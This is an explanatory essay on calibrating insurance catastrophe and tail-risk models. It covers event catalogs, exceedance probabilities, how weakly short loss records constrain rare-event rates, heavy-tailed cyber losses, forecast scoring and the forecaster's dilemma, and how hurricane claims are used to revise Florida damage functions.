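# Expert judgement and claims feedback in calibrating models of rare catastrophes

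## What a tail-risk model is and what it means to calibrate one

Tail risk is the chance of losses far larger than those seen in ordinary years, such as the loss from a hurricane that crosses a city when most storms hit empty coast. A tail-risk model assigns probabilities to such losses, including sizes that nobody has yet observed. Insurers have long used these models because they have to price disaster cover in advance and pay for the losses afterwards. They correct the models by asking experts and through claims feedback, which means comparing their output with the losses that policyholders later report.

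Insurance is a contract in which one party takes on another's possible loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. After a loss, the policyholder files a claim, a request for payment under the policy. The insurer usually subtracts a deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) and pays the rest up to an agreed maximum, the policy limit. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer charges the insurer a premium and pays part of its losses, often the part above some large amount.

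An insurer can set car insurance premiums from its own claims records, because it sees thousands of accident claims a year and next year will look much like the last. This method works only with plenty of data and a past that resembles the future, as explained in the primer on catastrophe models in *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Neither condition holds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An insurer may go decades without one and then face thousands of claims in a week, and old losses become a poorer guide to future ones as building codes, materials and the number of houses on the coast change. Insurers began using simulation much more after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

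### Building a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model is a tail-risk model that simulates many possible disasters and computes the insured loss from each. To model frequency, scientists first build a catalog of invented but physically plausible events. *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a brochure from Verisk, which sells such models, describes catalogs of tens of thousands of events. Each event has a strength, a location, a path and a yearly rate. A rate of 0.02 means one such event every 50 years on average. Each storm in the catalog represents a class of storms that could occur, and nobody expects that exact storm to happen.

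For each event, the model then works out the intensity at each address inside the affected area, measured as peak wind speed, depth of water or strength of shaking. The insurer supplies the addresses, along with what each building is made of and what it is worth.

The model then converts intensity into damage using damage functions. Engineers write these equations to turn a wind speed into the mean damage ratio, which is the expected share of a building's value lost. Two similar houses on the same street can suffer very different damage in the same gust, so modellers put a spread around the mean. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open-source modelling platform, calls this spread "secondary uncertainty".

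The model applies the policy terms last, and it has to apply them to the full range of possible damage rather than to the average. Suppose a house worth $300,000, insured with a $6,000 deductible, lies in the path of a simulated hurricane with a yearly rate of 0.02. If the house is equally likely to suffer no damage or 40% damage, the insurer pays either nothing or $114,000, which averages $57,000. Subtracting the deductible from the mean damage of 20%, or $60,000, would give $54,000, which is slightly too low. This one storm adds 0.02 × $57,000, or $1,140 a year, to the expected loss on the house.

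Policy terms can have a large effect on expected losses. In a worked example for Florida in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), a 2% deductible removes about 20% of expected hurricane wind losses in coastal Monroe County and about 73% in inland Orange County, where most storms do only light damage.

### From single events to a bad year

An insurer cares about the whole year. Let N be the number of events in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on their losses. The year's total loss is

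S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

In the compound Poisson model, the usual starting point, N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, where λ is the sum of the yearly rates of all the events. The chance of exactly n events is then e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!. Each loss is a separate random draw: an event of kind i, with rate λᵢ and loss Lᵢ, turns up with probability λᵢ/λ. Two formulas follow:

Expected yearly loss: E[S] = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + …

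Variance of the yearly loss: Var[S] = λ₁L₁² + λ₂L₂² + λ₃L₃² + …

The model assumes that one event doesn't change the chance of the next, which is often only roughly true. NAIC notes that some earthquake catalogs lower the chance of another large earthquake on a fault that has just released its energy. Storms can instead bunch together, and a modeller can allow for this by letting λ vary from year to year, which raises the chance of very bad years.

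In an invented example with three kinds of event, small events have a yearly rate of 0.1 and cost $10 million each, middling events have a rate of 0.02 and cost $100 million, and the rarest events have a rate of 0.004 and cost $1 billion. Multiplying each rate by its loss gives contributions of $1 million, $2 million and $4 million to the expected yearly loss, which totals $7 million. More than half of that total comes from the rarest events, which happen about once in 250 years.

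Suppose the rate of the billion-dollar event should have been 0.008. The expected loss then rises from $7 million to $11 million, even though the small and medium-sized events haven't changed.

Insurers usually summarise the range of possible years with an exceedance curve. For each amount of money, the curve gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance that the loss in a year is larger than that amount. Modellers draw one curve for the year's total loss and another for its largest single event. The two nearly coincide in the example because fewer than 1% of years contain two or more events. If the rates of all events costing more than a given amount add up to r, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − e^(−r), which gives a point on the curve. The return period is one divided by that chance.

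| Loss in a year above | Chance, with the rarest rate at 0.004 | Return period | Chance, with the rarest rate at 0.008 | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 11.7% | about 9 years | 12.0% | about 8 years |
| $50 million | 2.4% | about 42 years | 2.8% | about 36 years |
| $500 million | 0.4% | about 250 years | 0.8% | about 125 years |

Doubling the rarest rate barely moves the top row and halves the return period in the bottom one.

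A 100-year loss can occur in consecutive years or not for centuries, and NAIC warns against reading the return period as a schedule. In the example, the chance of at least one billion-dollar event is about 11% over 30 years and only about 63% over the full 250 years.

The American Academy of Actuaries splits the premium into expected loss, an expense load and a risk load, which pays for the capital an insurer must hold against a terrible year. In its illustration for hurricane wind in Monroe County, the expected loss is $13.82 per $1,000 of building cover and the risk load is $27.65, twice as much. Expenses bring the premium to $56.81 per $1,000, or $11,788 for a home insured for $207,500. Actuaries commonly base the risk load on the standard deviation of the modelled losses, which is even more sensitive to the largest losses than the mean is, because the variance formula uses squares. In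 the three-event example, the standard deviation is about $65 million, and doubling the rarest rate raises it to about $91 million. An error in that rate therefore affects both the expected loss and the risk load.

### Where judgement enters, and where claims do

No insurer has seen enough billion-dollar disasters to get a number like 0.004 by counting them, so someone has to estimate it by combining physics, geology, old records and opinion.

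Judgement comes in even earlier, in the choice of events to model. An event missing from the catalog has, in effect, a rate of zero. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, issued a guide to uncertainty in catastrophe models. Its announcement, *LMA aims to clarify cat model uncertainties* (2017), lists losses from unmodelled regions and perils first among five sources of uncertainty.

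Insurers can also choose the rates of the events in the catalog. According to TWIA (2025), the windstorm insurer for the Texas coast, vendors offer one set of rates that matches the long-term average and another for the next five years or so, because Atlantic hurricanes go through active and quiet decades. An insurer that picks one set is implicitly making a forecast about the climate.

Another part of the model is the shape of the tail, meaning how fast the rates fall as losses grow. In the three-event example, each step up is ten times as costly and a fifth as frequent, so each kind of event adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one below it. This is a heavy tail, a loss distribution in which a few extreme events make up much of the total. If the pattern continued one step further, a $10 billion event with a yearly rate of 0.0008 would add $8 million a year, more than the other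 three together. Policy limits may cap what the insurer pays, but below that cap somebody has to decide how large an event the catalog should include, and that decision can matter more than everything else in the model.

Engineers who write damage functions use detailed claims data from insurers, along with laboratory tests and surveys of damaged buildings, according to Verisk. Claims also show what repairs cost, including the temporary rise in the price of labour and materials after a disaster, which NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property*, a briefing for regulators, calls demand surge. The frequency of small events can be estimated fairly directly from claims. A company that suffers a $10 million event about every ten years will have a decent idea of that rate within a few decades.

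Actuaries sometimes build this division into the estimate. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 39* (2024), a draft of professional rules for US actuaries, allows them to derive the basic part of an estimate from past losses, capped at some level, and to take the part above the cap from a catastrophe model. With a cap of $100 million per event in the three-event example, the capped part accounts for $3.4 million of the $7 million average. The remaining $3.6 million depends on the model alone and comes entirely from the billion-dollar event.

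The boundary is blurred. An actuary has to restate old claims for today's prices, populations and building codes before using them, and each restatement involves judgement. Under the same draft, actuaries should consider changing their method if removing one past catastrophe from the data changes the answer too much, and they decide how much is too much. Insurers also sometimes adjust a model's output, or blend several models, to suit the business they write.

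### Calibration, fitting and the average

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. A loss with a return period of 20 years has a 5% chance of being exceeded in any given year. If a model is calibrated at that point on the curve, actual losses across many years and many portfolios exceed its 20-year loss about one time in 20. A model can be calibrated at 5% and wrong by a factor of two at 0.4%, so calling a whole model calibrated makes little sense without saying where on the curve. Calibration is also not enough to make a model useful. A model that gave every house in Florida the same statewide chance of damage could be calibrated for the state but useless for pricing a house in Monroe County.

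Fitting, unlike calibration, means choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches existing data. Suppose 50 years of records contain five $10 million losses, one $100 million loss and nothing larger. A model with yearly rates of 0.1 and 0.02 for these losses, and no billion-dollar event, fits the records perfectly. Its expected yearly loss is $3 million. If the three-event example describes the real world, the fitted model misses more than half of the expected yearly loss and assigns practically zero probability to a loss with a 0.4% chance of happening each year.

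People in the field often say "calibration" when they mean fitting. NAIC, for example, does this when it refers to the calibration framework of storm models, which is based on satellite and radar images. This loose usage does no harm among engineers who understand it, but it can lead outsiders to think that somebody has checked the probabilities.

A model can get the average loss right and still get the probabilities of extreme losses wrong. *FAQs About Average Annual Loss* (Sly and Ma, 2013) defines the average annual loss as the mean of the distribution behind the exceedance curve, and many different curves share a mean. Suppose a model gives the $10 million event a rate of 0.5, keeps the $100 million event at 0.02, and allows nothing worse. Its expected yearly loss is $5 million plus $2 million, the same $7 million as before. An insurer using it would charge about the right amount for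 expected losses but hold far too little capital, because the model leaves practically no chance of a year costing more than $500 million. Verisk expects its finished models to be unbiased against historical and real-time information. That is sensible, but a model could pass this test with badly wrong probabilities for the largest losses, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out on average.

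### The argument in three premises

The hope behind expert judgement and claims feedback is that together they bring a model closer to calibration in the tail, where it matters most and where data are scarcest. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Experts can give usable estimates where data are missing.
2. Losses reveal the errors in those estimates.
3. Repeated correction reaches the tail and not only the ordinary losses.

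If all three hold, a model built by experts and corrected using insurance claims should eventually give good probabilities, even for catastrophes that have rarely or never happened.

Whether an estimate is usable depends on the decision it has to support. Suppose a panel of experts agrees that the rate of the billion-dollar event lies somewhere between 0.002 and 0.008. The expected yearly loss then lies between $5 million and $11 million. That range might be narrow enough for an insurer that only wants to know whether to buy reinsurance, but probably not for one that has to quote a premium in a competitive market.

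Losses can reveal a model's errors only if they occur and the policy covers them, because otherwise no claim arrives. Someone must also work out why the actual loss differed from the modelled one. If a storm costs $30 million more than modelled, the simulated wind may have been too weak, the damage function may have underestimated the damage, or the repair prices may have been out of date. Each of these errors requires a different change to the model.

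The premise about repeated correction holds only if the losses insurers see can inform estimates of the losses they don't. Some parts of a model allow this. When engineers improve a damage function with claims from $10 million storms, they also change the modelled cost of a $1 billion storm, at least if milder wind indicates how buildings respond to extreme wind. But better damage functions don't change the yearly rate of 0.004, which is a separate number.

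## How little a loss record says about the rarest events

Suppose two experts disagree about whether the billion-dollar event in the three-event example has a yearly rate of 0.004 or 0.008. The insurer would probably need many centuries of its own loss data to tell which of them is right.

### Thirty years without a disaster

In the Poisson model, an event with yearly rate λ happens k times in n years with probability

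e^(−λn) (λn)^k / k!

The insurer can compare the two rates using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its record under one rate divided by the probability under the other. The probability of thirty years without the event is e^(−0.12), or 88.7%, at a rate of 0.004 and e^(−0.24), or 78.7%, at a rate of 0.008. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.13 to 1, because thirty years without the event were likely under both experts' rates.

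A disaster is only slightly more informative. The chance of exactly one event in thirty years is 0.12 × e^(−0.12), or 10.6%, at the lower rate and 0.24 × e^(−0.24), or 18.9%, at the higher one, so a single event gives odds of only about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the higher rate.

For k events in n years, the ratio in favour of 0.004 is e^(0.004n) / 2^k. Each year raises the odds by about 0.4% and each event halves them. If no event happens, the odds reach 20 to 1 when 0.004n equals the natural logarithm of 20, which takes about 750 years. It would probably take longer, because if the true rate is 0.004, the chance of no event in 750 years is only 5%. On average, there would be three events in that time, which would cut the odds from 20 to 1 to 2.5 to 1.

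The same formula gives the chance of n years without an event as e^(−λn), where λ is the yearly rate. This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so a record of n years with no events puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. For thirty years the bound is 0.1, or once a decade, which is 25 times the lower expert estimate. An insurer needs 375 years without an event to lower the bound to 0.008, and 750 to lower it to 0.004.

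The 95% means that any rate above the bound would have produced a record with no events less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate lies below the bound also depends on what the insurer believed before it looked at the record, so it need not be 95%.

A short record does have some value. Thirty years without an event are about 18 times as likely at an annual rate of 0.004 as at 0.1, so they are decent evidence against an estimate of one event every ten years. But insurers can easily read too much into a record with no losses. Milliman's *Catastrophe models*, an actuarial consultancy's guide to pitfalls, cites floods in Thailand and Australia and an earthquake in New Zealand in 2011 and 2012 as reminders to companies that so-called cold spots can produce large insured losses.

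### Heavy tails and the average loss

In the three-event example, an insurer that averaged thirty years of its losses instead of estimating event rates would usually get a figure well below the true average of $7 million a year, and occasionally one about five times as high. About 89% of thirty-year records contain no billion-dollar event, and those records average about $3 million a year. A record with one such event averages about $36 million a year.

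How much a loss record can reveal about the rarest events depends on how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is. Statisticians often describe a heavy tail with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds a large amount x is roughly C/x^ζ, where C is a constant. The exponent ζ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Losses ten times as large are 10^ζ times as rare, so each tenfold range of loss sizes contributes 10^(1−ζ) times as much to the mean as the range below it. These contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean only if ζ is above 1; otherwise the mean is infinite. The variance is infinite if ζ is 2 or less.

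In the three-event example, frequency falls fivefold at each step, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7. If that pattern continued forever, the expected loss would be infinite.

Collecting more data doesn't stabilise an average of this kind. The standard laws of large numbers guarantee that a sample average settles near the true mean only if that mean is finite (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). With an index of 0.7, the typical average of n losses grows roughly as n^0.43, so an insurer that collects ten times as many losses should expect an average about 2.7 times as high. In a simulation in Mostly Optimal's blog post *Infinite moments*, the running average of an infinite-mean distribution was still growing after 100 million draws.

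Researchers have looked for tails this heavy in cyber losses, which come from hacking, data breaches and computer failures. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, a working paper, used three databases. Advisen is a commercial collection of incidents, SAS OpRisk holds publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) lists data breaches. They ranked the largest losses in each and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of size, whose slope gives the tail index. They treated malicious events, such as hacks, separately from negligent ones, such as accidental disclosures. Their preferred estimates were:

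| Measure of loss | Type of event | Events used | Tail index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money (Advisen) | Malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Money (Advisen) | Negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Money (SAS) | Malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| Money (SAS) | Negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| Accounts affected (Advisen) | Malicious | 332 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
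| Accounts affected (Advisen) | Negligent | 27 | 0.74 | 0.35 to 1.14 |
| Records breached (PRC) | Malicious | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Records breached (PRC) | Negligent | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The same researchers published a journal article in 2025, which Mostly Optimal quotes as finding indices "consistently below the threshold of 1". The working paper's numbers support that description well for breached records but less well for money, where three of the four intervals include 1 and one of the estimates is above it. By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed cyber complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie and concluded that the expected loss is finite. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the victims who complain to the police may differ from the firms in the commercial databases.

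For a pure power law with an index ζ above 1, losses that exceed some threshold average ζ/(ζ−1) times that threshold. The average is 2.6 times the threshold for an index of 1.64 and 7.7 times for 1.15, and it is infinite for an index of 1 or less. The interval for negligent events in SAS covers all of these values, so it leaves open whether the average is even finite. Even a huge database can contain very few of the losses that determine the tail. Advisen held 111,253 incidents, but only 5,789 had a known financial loss after cleaning, and the estimate for malicious events is based on the largest 87.

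No company can lose an infinite amount of money, because the size of the world economy caps every loss. Policy limits cap what insurers pay at a much lower level. When the index is below 1, the expected payment depends heavily on where the cap lies. For example, if losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with an index of 0.9, an insurer with a policy limit of $10 million pays $3.6 million per loss on average. A limit of $100 million raises this to $6.8 million, and a limit of $1 billion raises it to $11 million. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds more to the average payment than the one before it.

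### Scoring the forecasters

Could the insurer score the two experts instead, and trust whichever does better? A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Every expert's expected squared error includes q(1 − q), even if the expert knows the true yearly probability q. If q is 0.004, an expert who says 0.008 adds 0.004², or 0.000016, to that error each year. The unavoidable part is about 250 times as large.

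The comparison also depends heavily on the few disaster years. The expert who says 0.008 falls behind by 0.000048 in each quiet year but gains about 0.008 in a disaster year, enough to offset about 166 quiet years. The expected gap between the experts reaches twice its standard error only after about 4,000 years.

A more sophisticated score can't get around this. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no test between two fully specified hypotheses beats the likelihood ratio at the same rate of false alarms, so the likelihood calculation above already extracts the record's information for choosing between 0.004 and 0.008. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the lemma to explain why scores designed to emphasise extreme outcomes generally did no better than ordinary scores in their simulations.

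Scoring forecasters only on the years when disaster struck can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Lerch and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it exactly. An "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But when they kept only the outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

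If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. In the billion-dollar case, an expert who predicted the event with certainty every year would get a perfect Brier score in the years when it happened. Insurers seem to judge models in a similar way. According to a source quoted by Insurance Journal (2023), most of the industry's complaints about catastrophe models come after a disaster more extreme than the model had predicted. Such a disaster is some evidence against the model, but even if a model is calibrated, losses will exceed its 100-year level about once a century. A fair comparison includes all the years in which the model gave a small chance of disaster and none came.

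Reviewing forecasts only after disasters rewards those that exaggerate the risk. A score can legitimately give extremes more weight while still counting every case, but it can err in the opposite direction. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a heavy-tailed forecast with one whose tail was too light, using weights that counted only the region above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the tests increasingly favoured the light-tailed forecast. When no observation lies above the threshold, the forecast that gives that region the least probability gets the best score. Before the first disaster, a tail-weighted score therefore tends to favour forecasts that understate the risk.

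A long enough record would eventually reveal the probability of one specific event, but the shape of the tail is even harder to determine. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring function can reliably reward people for reporting the true tail index. Such a function does exist for the mean, which is therefore called elicitable. Forecasters who are penalised by the squared difference between their number and the outcome minimise their expected penalty by reporting the mean.

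No score can ensure that reporting the true tail index does strictly better on average than reporting any other. A mixture of a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution has the heavy tail index, however small the heavy-tailed share, because only the heavy-tailed part matters far enough out. If such a score existed, reporting the light index would score better on average when all the data came from the light-tailed distribution, and reporting the heavy index would score better when they all came from the heavy-tailed one. The expected difference between the two scores changes linearly as the heavy-tailed share rises from 0 to 1, so the two reports would tie at some mixture. But the true index of that mixture is the heavy one, which would have to score strictly better, so a tie is a contradiction.

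Even when forecasters report a whole distribution instead of a single number, a good score doesn't show that they have the tail right. Statisticians call a score proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, for any proper score and any true distribution, there are forecasts with a much heavier tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible. They construct one by mixing a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one, which barely changes the expected score but sharply raises the tail index.

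This result is less damaging for insurers than it may sound, because they rarely need the tail index itself. They want a 250-year loss or the average loss beyond it, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that such quantities have better scoring properties. But an insurer with thirty years of data has to extrapolate to estimate a 250-year loss, and it often uses the tail index to do so. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper, lists among its limitations that some features of the tail can't be elicited and that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

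### Late, capped, outdated and missing losses

So far we have assumed that the record is short but accurate. Real records have other defects: claims arrive late, limits and exclusions hide large losses, conditions change, and the worst losses may leave no insurer or observer to record them.

Delays in reporting and recording incidents make recent years look safer than they were. In the Advisen data, Eling and colleagues found an average of 182 days between a cyber incident and its first notice, with a median of 33. Entry into the database took another 836 days on average. Raw counts of malicious incidents seemed to fall towards the end of the data, whichever year the researchers looked from. After correcting for the delay, they found roughly exponential growth over two decades. Costs can take even longer to appear than incidents. According to a study by the cyber risk company Resilience,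 reported in Carrier Management (2026), criminals are shifting from locking up systems to stealing data, and the legal and regulatory costs of a data theft can continue for years.

Policy limits and exclusions keep the size of the largest losses out of an insurer's claims data. If a policy pays at most $1 million, a loss of $1 million and a loss of $1 billion produce the same claim, and an exclusion can reduce the claim to zero. Eling and colleagues describe cyber insurers as mostly offering cover below $1 million, and cite an estimate that more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. Such an insurer may have excellent data on how often its customers suffer incidents but almost none on how bad the worst incidents are. It can ask customers about their uninsured losses, but they have no claim to file and may prefer not to disclose them.

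Old data become less useful as the risk changes. The calculation that gave 750 years assumed a constant rate, but hardly any insured risk has stayed constant since the thirteenth century. Even a thirty-year record can be too long. If the rate of some event has doubled every ten years, the average rate over the last thirty years is only 42% of today's rate. Using just the last five years would leave the insurer with even fewer events, and adjusting the old data for the trend would make the answer depend on the insurer's view of the trend.

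Thompson's *Escape from Model Land* (2024) separates interpolation, where confidence can rest on data, from extrapolation, where it rests on expert judgement about the quality of the assumptions. *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024), from the insurance broker WTW, argues that machine-learning and other data-driven models also involve such judgements, through their objective functions and the limits of their data, and that these can be hard for users to see.

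The last defect is survivorship bias. Suppose ten insurers each cover one region for thirty years, and a billion-dollar event bankrupts one of them. An analyst who then surveys the nine remaining companies will collect 270 company-years of data with no such event. A careful analyst would also look for the bankrupt company's files, but nobody could recover the missing data after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

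In that extreme case the silent record may provide no evidence about the rate. Anyone who reads a history of human survival will find no event that killed everyone, whether the yearly rate was 0.004 or 0.008, so on this reasoning the ratio of 1.13 to 1 falls to exactly 1 to 1. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that the reader's own existence is less likely at the higher rate and should count as evidence for the lower one. Even if they are right, the record provides only the same weak evidence as an ordinary silent record.

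### Pooling regions and firms

An insurer can get more evidence without waiting by looking beyond its own records. Twenty-five regions observed for thirty years give 750 region-years. If the regions are independent and all have the same rate, thirty years with no events in any of them give the same odds of 20 to 1 as 750 years with no events in a single region.

Pooling also helps to check models as a group. If 250 unrelated models each give an estimate of the 250-year loss, then on average about one of those losses should be exceeded every year. Ten such events in a year would be strong evidence that the models underestimate the losses. Lerch and colleagues say that sorting cases by forecast is sound in principle, unlike sorting them by outcome. But an insurer couldn't use the pooled test to tell whether its own model is among the bad ones.

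Rates also differ between regions. Suppose half the regions have a rate of 0.001 and the other half 0.007. The pooled estimate will tend towards 0.004, which is the average for the group but not the rate of any region in it. An insurer that based every premium on 0.004 would collect four times the expected loss from the safer regions and a little over half of it from the more dangerous ones. To do better, someone has to decide which regions are alike, and there are too few losses to settle that.

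Correlation then takes back much of the remaining gain. If the yearly outcomes of m regions have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average across them is only as precise as an average across

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent regions. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty-five regions are worth about seven, and thirty years of data shrink from 750 region-years to about 220. Adding more regions soon stops helping, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this case. Even a million regions would supply the equivalent of only 300 independent region-years.

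A single event can cause losses in many countries at once. Eling recounts in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that on 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, was spreading across 150 countries. An analyst who pooled national records would find 150 entries for this one event. Similarly, a year without a worldwide attack counts as only one quiet year when estimating how often such attacks happen, however many countries' records the analyst pools.

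Pooling firms has the same problem. A thousand firms observed for ten years provide 10,000 firm-years, which is plenty for estimating how often a single firm suffers a breach, but only ten years of evidence about an attack on software they all use. According to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*, modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re suggests that a single malware event could cost insurers as much as a full year of cyber premiums worldwide. That figure has to come from models because no such event is in the claims data.

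When losses have very heavy tails, pooling can make extreme outcomes more likely, even if the losses are independent. Suppose 100 firms agree to share their losses equally. For a very large amount, the chance that each firm's share exceeds it is about 100^(1−ζ) times the chance that a single firm's own loss would have, where ζ is the tail index. Sharing makes such an outcome 100 times less likely when ζ is 2, but about four times more likely when ζ is 0.7, because each firm is now exposed to 99 other possible sources of an enormous loss. Policy limits prevent this by capping the losses that firms share, but they also keep the enormous losses out of the pooled claims data.

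## How claims correct hurricane, storm and wildfire models

A hurricane counts as only one event when modellers estimate how often hurricanes strike, but it can lead to a hundred thousand claims, each recording the damage a particular wind did to a particular house. Modellers can therefore use claims to learn far more about damage than about frequency.

### From claims to a new damage function

*A Scalable and Automatic Validation Process for Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*, by Tian, Ha and colleagues, describes how researchers compare claims with the output of a model funded by Florida's insurance regulator and developed by several universities. They start with policies rather than claims, so for Hurricane Charley, which reached Florida on 13 August 2004, they keep every policy in force that day, including those with no claims. Leaving out the undamaged houses would make the wind look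 far more destructive than it was.

A program then cleans the records. Insurers misspell counties, leave out deductibles and enter impossible construction years, so the program fills gaps with simple rules, such as replacing a missing deductible with an average. It also assigns each house a location, sometimes only a ZIP code. The model reconstructs the real storm and computes the strongest three-second gust at each location, allowing for the trees and buildings that slow the wind. It then calculates the expected damage and payments from these gusts, and the researchers compare the results with what the insurer paid, by county, type of construction and type of cover.

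Deductibles complicate the comparison between claims and modelled damage. Suppose ten houses, each with a $6,000 deductible, face the same gust. Six suffer $4,000 of damage and four suffer $15,000. The insurer pays four claims of $9,000. Adding back the deductible recovers the $15,000 of damage to those four houses but misses the damage to the other six, so the estimated average across all ten is $6,000 instead of $8,400. In its model documentation, Florida International University (2023) reports 29,372 claims with no loss in one insurer's files, probably because the damage was below the deductible. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by applying deductibles and limits to the modelled damage and comparing the resulting payments with actual claim payments.

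Suppose 1,000 such houses face the same gust. The damage function predicts that 600 will escape damage, 300 will lose 5% of their value and 100 will lose 30%. The predicted payout after deductibles is $11.1 million. In fact 150 houses lose 30%, and the insurer pays $15.3 million, or 38% more. If nearby weather stations confirm the modelled gusts and repairs cost what the model assumed, the damage function is probably wrong. An engineer might raise the chance of heavy damage from 10% to 15%, which raises the mean damage ratio at this wind speed from 4.5% to 6%. This increases the estimated losses from every simulated storm with similar gusts, including storms much larger than the one behind the claims.

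The last step is to test the new function on a storm that wasn't used to revise it, because a function adjusted to match Hurricane Charley will match that storm even if the adjustment was wrong.

### What Hurricane Andrew changed

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida south of Miami on 24 August 1992 as a Category 5 storm, the highest class of wind speed. It destroyed more than 63,500 houses and damaged more than 124,000. Catastrophe models already existed, but most insurers relied on their own recent losses, which came from decades with few severe storms in Florida. Karen Clark, whose company AIR sold one of the models, told clients within hours that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers found this hard to believe. Insurers eventually paid about $15.5 billion, and about a dozen failed.

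Andrew discredited the practice of judging hurricane risk by recent losses. As evidence that a Category 5 landfall was more likely than people had thought, it was only one event. But it also produced something modellers had lacked, namely a large number of claims from houses in extreme winds. They still use these claims. Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (2025), a presentation to state reviewers, lists the claims behind the model's damage functions. For homes other than manufactured ones, they are:

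| Hurricane | Insurers | Claims | Losses | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew (1992) | 1 | 80,239 | $2,002 million | $25,000 |
| Erin (1995) | 1 | 23,338 | $47 million | $2,000 |
| Charley (2004) | 5 | 142,583 | $1,973 million | $13,800 |
| Frances (2004) | 5 | 122,293 | $1,342 million | $11,000 |
| Jeanne (2004) | 5 | 97,823 | $705 million | $7,200 |
| Dennis (2005) | 4 | 8,641 | $48 million | $5,600 |
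| Katrina (2005, Florida only) | 4 | 7,946 | $68 million | $8,600 |
| Wilma (2005) | 4 | 92,213 | $1,524 million | $16,500 |

These 575,000 claims come from eight storms. Only Andrew struck Florida as a Category 5, and all its claims in the table come from a single insurer. So the claims provide much more evidence about how houses fail in moderate winds than in the strongest ones.

Engineers use calculations to fill gaps in the claims data. For each typical house and wind speed, the Florida team simulates 40,000 combinations of damage to roofs, walls, windows and doors, using strengths measured in laboratories and on real buildings. The simulations cover gusts from 50 to 250 miles per hour. Hurricane Andrew's strongest gusts were about 177 miles per hour, so above that speed the damage functions depend on engineering and judgement. Extrapolating damage is probably safer than extrapolating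 event rates, because engineers can at least test roofs until they fail.

### The Florida model against the claims

Florida requires modellers to compare their hurricane models with claims. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts that reviews these models. One of its purposes under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* is to resolve conflicts among actuaries over how to project losses. Insurers can use an approved model when they ask the state to approve their home insurance prices.

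The commission's standards for the 2025 review required a model to reproduce past hurricane losses without bias, using data from more than one insurer. Those losses had to include Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and, as far as data were available, Ian (2022). The standards also required damage functions to combine claims with engineering analysis, backed by laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms.

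Another standard forbids one part of a model from compensating for bias in another. Suppose a model makes the wind too weak and the houses too fragile. The two errors may cancel for one storm, so that the modelled total matches the claims, but they may not cancel in a stronger storm or for houses of a different age. Modellers therefore check the modelled wind against weather instruments before they use claims to judge the damage function.

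For its 2025 review, the Florida team compared modelled and actual losses for 76 insurer-hurricane pairs, covering 25 insurers and ten hurricanes, and found no significant difference. Other modellers have used smaller samples. Tian and colleagues, who had 66 pairs in an earlier version, counted between 10 and 22 in the tests of four private models.

Florida International University's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports a correlation of 0.965 between actual and modelled losses. That is high, but the correlation would be the same if every modelled loss were doubled. The document also reports Lin's concordance coefficient, which multiplies the correlation by a factor that falls below 1 when the modelled losses are systematically too high, too low, too spread out or too compressed. Here the factor is 0.949, so the coefficient is 0.965 × 0.949, or 0.916. This is good evidence that the model gets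 the size of past losses roughly right.

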